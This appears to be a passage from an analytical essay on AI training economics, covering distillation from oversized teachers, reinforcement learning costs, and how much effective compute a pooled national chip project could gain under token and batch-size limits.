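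In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) tested this with students and teachers of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. They found that the student's loss depended on the teacher only through the teacher's own loss. Teachers trained with different splits of the same compute between parameters and text fell on the same curve of student loss against teacher loss. A larger-than-optimal teacher should therefore be as useful as a balanced one with equal loss.

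Distilling from an existing teacher takes about

6 × student parameters × tokens + 2 × teacher parameters × tokens

Distilling the 280-billion-parameter teacher into a 35-billion-parameter student takes 3.7 times as much compute per token as ordinary training of the student, mostly because the teacher must process each token too. Ordinary training would take 3.6 trillion tokens to bring the student to the teacher's loss, so distillation saves compute only if it needs less than about 1 trillion. Between 1 trillion and 3.6 trillion tokens, distillation takes more compute but fewer serial steps, which is worthwhile for a developer with idle chips. Running the teacher needn't add serial steps, since other chips can compute its predictions in parallel.

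Training the student takes additional time. With 1 trillion tokens and the same batch size, it takes 1.8 times as many steps as training the teacher did, though each step may be shorter. The developer would probably have to release the large model first and replace it with the student later.

It is less certain that the student can match the teacher. Busbridge and colleagues found that distillation beats ordinary training only when the student's training compute is below a threshold, which rises with the student's size. If the developer also counts the compute used to train the teacher, and trains only one student, ordinary training is always better. So distillation can make use of a large model that the developer wanted anyway, but it doesn't justify training one.

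Busbridge's team observed that beyond some point, a better teacher produced a worse student. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the best teacher also depends on how long the student trains, so a longer run may help the student learn from a stronger teacher.

Extra width may also make distillation less effective. In *KDFP* (2026), students trained to match the teacher's internal representations as well as its predictions learned slightly less from a 6.9-billion-parameter teacher than from one with 2.8 billion. The two teachers differed only in width, and the larger one was twice as wide as the student. A batch-limited developer's model would be unusually wide, so it may be better suited to methods that match only the predictions.

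Estimates of how much of the teacher's advantage passes to the student vary by task. *Rec-Distill* (2026) reports that in recommendation systems, rather than language models, 73% of the gain from a larger teacher passed to the student. In *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026), the students were made by cutting a language model to half its size. Training them on the teacher's written reasoning restored some of the general knowledge they had lost, but their size still limited the recovery.

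### Reinforcement learning at the higher price

A larger model also needs more compute before anyone uses it. In reinforcement learning after pretraining, the model attempts tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes successful ones more likely. For a model with N parameters, each token of an attempt takes 2 × N operations to generate and about 6 × N to train on. With the same chips and time, a model ten times larger can therefore generate and train on only about a tenth as many tokens.

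The drawback of a larger model matters more as reinforcement learning takes up more of the training compute. Dean offered exploratory guesses that post-training, which includes reinforcement learning, used 40% of OpenAI's training compute in 2024 and would use 60% of a leading company's in 2026. A developer with idle chips can generate more attempts in parallel but still has to make the updates in sequence, so the schedule has to leave time for them before the deadline.

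Training a small model first may save some of this compute. In *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models of 0.5 billion to 14 billion parameters on mathematics problems. They then used each model as a teacher for students of every size. The student wrote its own answers and the teacher scored each token, for at most 580 updates. The 14-billion-parameter student reached 77.7% with the smallest teacher and 87.3% with a teacher of its own size, the latter about as good as direct reinforcement learning. Every student larger than its teacher ended up better than that teacher. A developer could therefore run reinforcement learning on a small model and use it to teach the large one, but would lose some accuracy.

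The results were less encouraging when the teacher was large and the student small. The 0.5-billion-parameter student scored 40.8% with a 3-billion-parameter teacher but only 37.7% with the 14-billion-parameter one. Increasing the teacher's size beyond the student's generally brought no further gain. These experiments cover one family of models and one subject, but they suggest that a student much smaller than its teacher may recover little of the teacher's extra skill.

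DeepSeek uses the same kind of distillation to merge several specialists into one model. It uses reinforcement learning to train separate models for areas such as mathematics and coding, then trains a single student on their scores. Since the specialists don't depend on one another, a developer with enough chips could train them at the same time.

### A product and a deadline

For a product with many users, the compute needed to serve them is decisive. In the worked example, serving 100 trillion tokens takes seven times as much compute with the 280-billion-parameter model as with the 35-billion-parameter model, though both reach the same loss. Chips for serving users are also scarce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A company that has to charge for each token would do better to wait for the smaller model, unless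 customers will pay several times as much to get that quality sooner.

The compute needed to run a model matters less to an actor who wants the most capable model by a certain date. If the larger model will process only 100 billion tokens, running it adds 6% to its training compute. Smaller models with the same loss wouldn't be ready by then, so the compute they save in use doesn't help before the deadline.

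DeepSeek's Pro and Flash models suggest which tasks justify the higher cost of running a larger model. The two trained on almost the same amount of text, so comparing them roughly shows the effect of enlarging a model while keeping its training text fixed. Flash, the smaller model, performs comparably to Pro on reasoning tasks when given a larger thinking budget. It does worse on tests of knowledge and on the most complex agent tasks, in which a model must carry out many steps on its own. An actor who needs those abilities may be willing to run fewer copies of a larger model.

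But some actors with deadlines also need many copies. Dean expected a leading company to run about 300,000 copies of a 10-trillion-parameter model for AI research in early 2027. If the model were ten times larger and arithmetic speed were the limit, the same chips would run about 30,000 copies at the same speed. The larger model would have to be good enough to make up for having 90% fewer copies.

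## How does this change the payoff from pooling compute into one run?

Pooling gives one training run the chips that several developers would otherwise use separately. In the baseline case, where a run can process at most 253 trillion tokens in three months, pooling keeps its full value until the run reaches about 2 × 10^28 FLOP. Past that limit, extra compute mostly goes into adding parameters, and each increase brings a smaller gain. Five times the compute is worth about 13 months of ordinary growth for a run well below the limit, 11 months for one at the limit, and seven months for one already at ten times the limit.

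### How many chips could a pool contain?

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, estimated what the US government could train by consolidating private chips and spending as much, relative to GDP, as it did on the Manhattan Project or Apollo. They made the estimate in two ways:

- Apollo took 0.8% of GDP at its peak, or about $244 billion a year today. Three years of such spending would buy enough chips for 1.2 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.
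- Extrapolating Nvidia's revenue gives about 27 million H100-equivalents in the US, enough for around 3 × 10^29 FLOP.

Their headline figure is 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 500 times the 4 × 10^26 FLOP estimated for xAI's Grok 3, the largest run known at the time. As a check, 27 million H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization would do 1.9 × 10^29 FLOP in 100 days.

Most of the 500-fold increase would come from ordinary growth. If the largest run grows four- to fivefold a year, it grows 50- to 100-fold between early 2025 and the end of 2027 without any project. Berg and Ho estimate that consolidation alone would multiply the largest project's compute by four or five, putting it about a year ahead of the trend. They assume the project would devote the same share of its chips to its largest run as developers do now.

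Newer data broadly support that multiple. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20% to 30% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. The range is wide because buyers had received about 20 million H100-equivalents, but probably only 12 million to 16 million were running. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the US. The table combines these estimates.

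| Members of the pool | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | Multiple of OpenAI's compute |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI alone | 1.7 million | 1 |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | 3.4 million | 2 |
| Those three, Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier lab | 5.8 million | 3.4 |
| All working chips in the US | 8.6 to 11.5 million | 5 to 7 |
| All working chips in the world | 12 to 16 million | 7 to 9 |

OpenAI may not have been the largest developer, since Epoch AI estimates that DeepMind had between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. If DeepMind had 2.5 million, pooling every working chip in the US would provide only 3.4 to 4.6 times its compute. China has about 10% of the compute, so by the same arithmetic, pooling all its chips would have provided slightly less compute than OpenAI had.

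A US pool would need only a few owners to cooperate. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Some consolidation is already happening through rentals. For example, Anthropic has agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data center.

Pooling will multiply the leading developers' compute by less if their compute keeps growing faster than the industry's. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two developers start with 20% of the world's compute, and their compute grows a third faster than the total. They hold 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. Pooling every other chip with theirs would multiply their combined compute by five at the start but by 1.25 at the end.

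The stock of chips has grown faster than Berg and Ho expected. Sales through the third quarter of 2025 totaled about 16 million H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI reports that compute capacity has since grown 2.6-fold in a year. If that rate applies to the whole stock, buyers had received about 42 million H100-equivalents by the autumn of 2026, some 30 million of them in the US. The US may already have the 27 million that Berg and Ho projected for the end of 2027, although not all of these chips are running and most are being used for other work.

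### Below the token cap

Suppose the largest separate run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP, slightly more than Grok 3, and pooling multiplies this by five. At 20 tokens per parameter, the separate run trains a model with 2.0 trillion parameters on 41 trillion tokens. The pooled run trains one with 4.6 trillion parameters on 91 trillion tokens, which is 36% of the three-month token cap. The pooled run can therefore stay compute-optimal and gets five times the effective compute.

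The largest runs have probably grown since then. Epoch AI has little data on closed models after early 2025, but growth of four- to fivefold a year would put the largest run of autumn 2026 at 4 × 10^27 to 6 × 10^27 FLOP. A pool five times that size would have 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^28 FLOP, which is at or just past the limit. Even at the upper figure, a developer who put the excess into parameters would lose less than 2% of the pool's effective compute.

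### Past the token cap

Berg and Ho's national project would use 500 times as much compute as Grok 3, or 2 × 10^29 FLOP. The first fiftyfold increase would reach the baseline limit of 2 × 10^28 FLOP without loss. Over the remaining tenfold increase, the text could not grow with the model. By the effective-compute formula, that tenfold increase would raise effective compute by a factor of 6.4 if the developer only widens the layers. The full 500-fold increase would then raise effective compute about 320-fold.

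If the developer also adds layers at the usual rate, each step takes longer, so the last tenfold increase contributes a factor of only 2.7 and the total is about 140.

The wide version would have about 130 trillion parameters, roughly three times as many as a compute-optimal model trained with the same compute, and would train on about 1.9 tokens per parameter. Experiments on far smaller models give some support for the Chinchilla law at that token ratio, but the model's shape requires more extrapolation. With 100 layers, it would be more than 3,000 times as wide as it is deep, far beyond any width-to-depth ratio in the experiments described earlier.

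The figure of 320 also assumes that the run at the limit is exactly compute-optimal. If we calculate the losses from its parameters and tokens, the refitted Chinchilla law gives about 360 and the unrounded original fit gives about 150. The original fit is less favorable because compute-optimal training requires far more text under that fit at this scale.

These losses affect the case for pooling. The next table shows what five times the compute is worth at different starting points, assuming the separate developer has already used the same method to get past the limit.

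| Largest separate run (FLOP) | Gain from five times the compute, width only | Gain with the usual growth in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 2 × 10^28 | 4.0 | 2.6 |
| 2 × 10^29 | 2.3 | None |

In the last row, a developer who adds layers at the usual rate has already passed the point where a larger model helps. If pooled chips could only be used to enlarge the model this way, the developer would do better to leave them out of the run.

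### What the gains are worth in years

The number of years of growth equivalent to a gain is the gain's logarithm divided by the logarithm of the yearly growth factor. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that the training compute of the most notable models has grown 4.1-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI estimates four- to fivefold yearly growth for frontier language models.

| Increase | Effective-compute gain | Years of growth at 4 times a year | Years at 5 times a year |
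|---|---|---|---|
| Fivefold pool, below the cap | 5 | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| National project, no loss | 500 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| National project, width only | 320 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| National project, usual growth in depth | 140 | 3.6 | 3.1 |

The national project therefore loses three to four months of progress to the token cap if it only widens the model, and 10 or 11 months if it adds layers as usual.

The larger figures in the table count all growth since early 2025, most of which would happen anyway. Berg and Ho estimate that the project itself would accelerate growth by about two years. Subtracting the loss would leave about 20 months with the wide model and 13 or 14 months with the deeper one. But this subtraction assumes that everyone else's effective compute keeps growing at the old rate. If batches and networks don't improve, a separate developer will reach the same limit a little later and have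 the same loss, so the project would still reach any given level of effective compute about two years earlier.

If training compute grew more slowly, a given pool would equal more months of growth. Frontier developers can't grow faster than the chip industry forever, and Epoch AI finds that quarterly additions to the world's AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If training compute grew at that rate, pooling five times as much compute would equal almost 21 months of growth instead of about a year.

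### A shorter deadline or a larger batch

The efficient limit is proportional to the square of the run's duration. If the project has one month instead of three, the limit falls ninefold, to about 2 × 10^27 FLOP, and the token cap falls to 84 trillion. Pooling compute to make a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP five times larger would take it just past this limit, with almost no loss of efficiency.

The national project would lose much more. It would also need three times as many chips to do the same amount of arithmetic in a month.

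A larger critical batch size and a smaller number format both have the opposite effect. The baseline limit assumes 16-bit numbers, but Berg and Ho assume 8-bit ones. Halving the size of each number doubles both the chips' arithmetic speed and the rate at which they can exchange numbers. Each step then takes half as long, so the token cap doubles and the compute limit rises fourfold.

The table shows how these assumptions affect the national project if the developer only widens the model. Both gains are relative to Grok 3's compute.

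| Assumption | Efficient limit (FLOP) | Gain in compute | Gain in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 × 10^28 | 500 | 320 |
| One month, three times the chips | 2 × 10^27 | 500 | 100 |
| One month, same chips | 2 × 10^27 | 167 | 65 |
| 8-bit numbers | 8 × 10^28 | 500 | 465 |
| Kaplan's loss law for the batch | 1.5 × 10^29 | 500 | 497 |
| Zhang and colleagues' data law for the batch | 4 × 10^33 | 500 | 500 |

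Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's full simulation was similarly sensitive. When they replaced their cautious assumption about batch growth with DeepSeek's faster rule, the limit rose from 2 × 10^28 to 3 × 10^33 FLOP. They consider the higher figure rather optimistic, but the project needs only a small part of that increase. A batch of 13 million tokens would be enough, and developers already use much larger ones.

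So the loss in the baseline case is probably too high, unless those larger batches are mostly wasteful or the deadline is very short.

### Time for trial runs

Berg and Ho point out that a sudden increase in scale involves serial work outside the main run. Developers first do scaling experiments and "derisking" runs, which are meant to catch problems before they become expensive. Berg and Ho suggest this may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took more time and human effort to train than expected.

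This objection applies more strongly to a 500-fold increase in compute than to a fivefold increase from pooling, which is only about a year's normal growth. It also applies more strongly to a larger-than-optimal model, since the developer would have to test an unusual shape and unusually few tokens per parameter as well as a new scale.

The project could do much of this testing on smaller models. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the tokens, has the same ratio of tokens to parameters but takes 1% of the compute. If the full run takes three months, a trial with the same batch size and step time would take nine days. It would use about a tenth of the pool, so ten variants could run at once. If the critical batch size grows with the number of training tokens, D, as D^0.47, the trial needs a smaller batch and takes about 27 days, but uses fewer chips.

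Small trials can't reveal every problem. Chip failures are rare enough to cause little trouble in a small cluster, but in a cluster of millions of chips they will happen often enough to interrupt a run. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect such failures to be "nontrivial but likely manageable" in clusters of a million chips or more.

Trials that have to finish before the main run starts leave less time for that run. If a project has six months and spends two of them on trials, its token cap falls by a third and its efficient limit by more than half. A developer who expects to need a larger-than-optimal model should therefore start testing the model's shape before the compute pool is ready.

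### Chips at many sites

The chips in a national pool would be spread across many data centers. The largest data center in May 2026 was Meta's Prometheus, with 760,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. The project's 27 million would fill about 36 sites of that size.

For a fivefold pool, this may not matter. With 8-bit arithmetic at 40% utilization, Prometheus alone could do about 5 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, twice what the pooled run in the earlier example needs. The record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since 2024. Meta's planned Hyperion site would have 3.7 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2028, enough for 2.6 × 10^28 FLOP. A single site could then reach the baseline limit without a link to another.

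The full project would need several sites. Six planned US sites, including Hyperion, would together have about 14 million H100-equivalents by April 2028. Berg and Ho argue that all 27 million H100-equivalents could run in one place on 7.4 gigawatts, but that power estimate is probably too low. They seem to assume that a chip running at 40% utilization draws only 40% of its power. Without that reduction, their estimate would be about 18 gigawatts. OpenAI's data centers had 1.9 gigawatts for 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. Starting from that ratio, 27 million would need about 15 gigawatts even if chips became 40% more energy-efficient each year for two years.

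How well one run can use several sites depends on how the developer splits the work. If each site trains its own copies of the model, it has to receive almost two numbers per parameter at every step to combine the gradients. For the model with 130 trillion parameters and a step of 0.125 seconds, that is about 34,000 terabits per second. If each site holds different layers instead, it only has to pass on the intermediate results for each token, which takes about 170 terabits per second in each direction, some 200 times less.

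Splitting by layers also suits a wider model, because making the model ten times larger through width multiplies the traffic between sites by only 3.2, while gradient traffic would grow tenfold. The main difficulty is distance, since a signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 kilometers through optical fiber. With eight sites that far apart in a chain, the forward and backward passes could add 70 milliseconds to the 125-millisecond step and cut the token cap by more than a third.

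The pool would also contain different kinds of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts them into H100-equivalents by comparing their rated peak speeds for 8-bit arithmetic. This comparison doesn't account for how fast the chips exchange data, which has a large effect on the token cap. Google's and Amazon's chips would count towards the 27 million, but a run that mixed them with Nvidia's might have to wait for the slowest chips. The project could give each site one kind of chip and assign each site a suitable number of layers, or it could train separate models and combine their predictions.

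### Other uses for the chips

Chips in the pool can't serve users or run experiments during the training run. Renting 27 million H100s for 100 days would cost about $230 billion at the 2024 price of $3.50 an hour that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph cite. Epoch AI reports that rental prices rose about 30% in 2026. Anthropic is paying up to $15 billion a year for part of Colossus 2 and for Colossus 1, which has around 300,000 H100-equivalents.

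The newest chips may be especially valuable for running models. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for raw arithmetic. A pool could keep its newest chips running models and train on the older ones, if the older chips' networks are fast enough.

Whoever controls the pool doesn't have to put every chip into one run. Under the baseline assumptions, a tenth of the national project's compute is enough for a compute-optimal run at the limit, with 50 times Grok 3's effective compute. Adding the other nine-tenths multiplies the run's effective compute by 6.4, which is equivalent to 14 to 16 months of growth. The choice is between that gain and using about 24 million chips for something else for 100 days.

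If the project wants to run many copies of its model, the smaller run has a further advantage, because its model takes about a tenth of the arithmetic per token. If the project wants the most capable model by a fixed date, experiments on the remaining chips would have to find methods that make the smaller run 6.4 times as effective, and find them early enough to use in that run. If larger batches remove the token cap, the required improvement rises to ten times.
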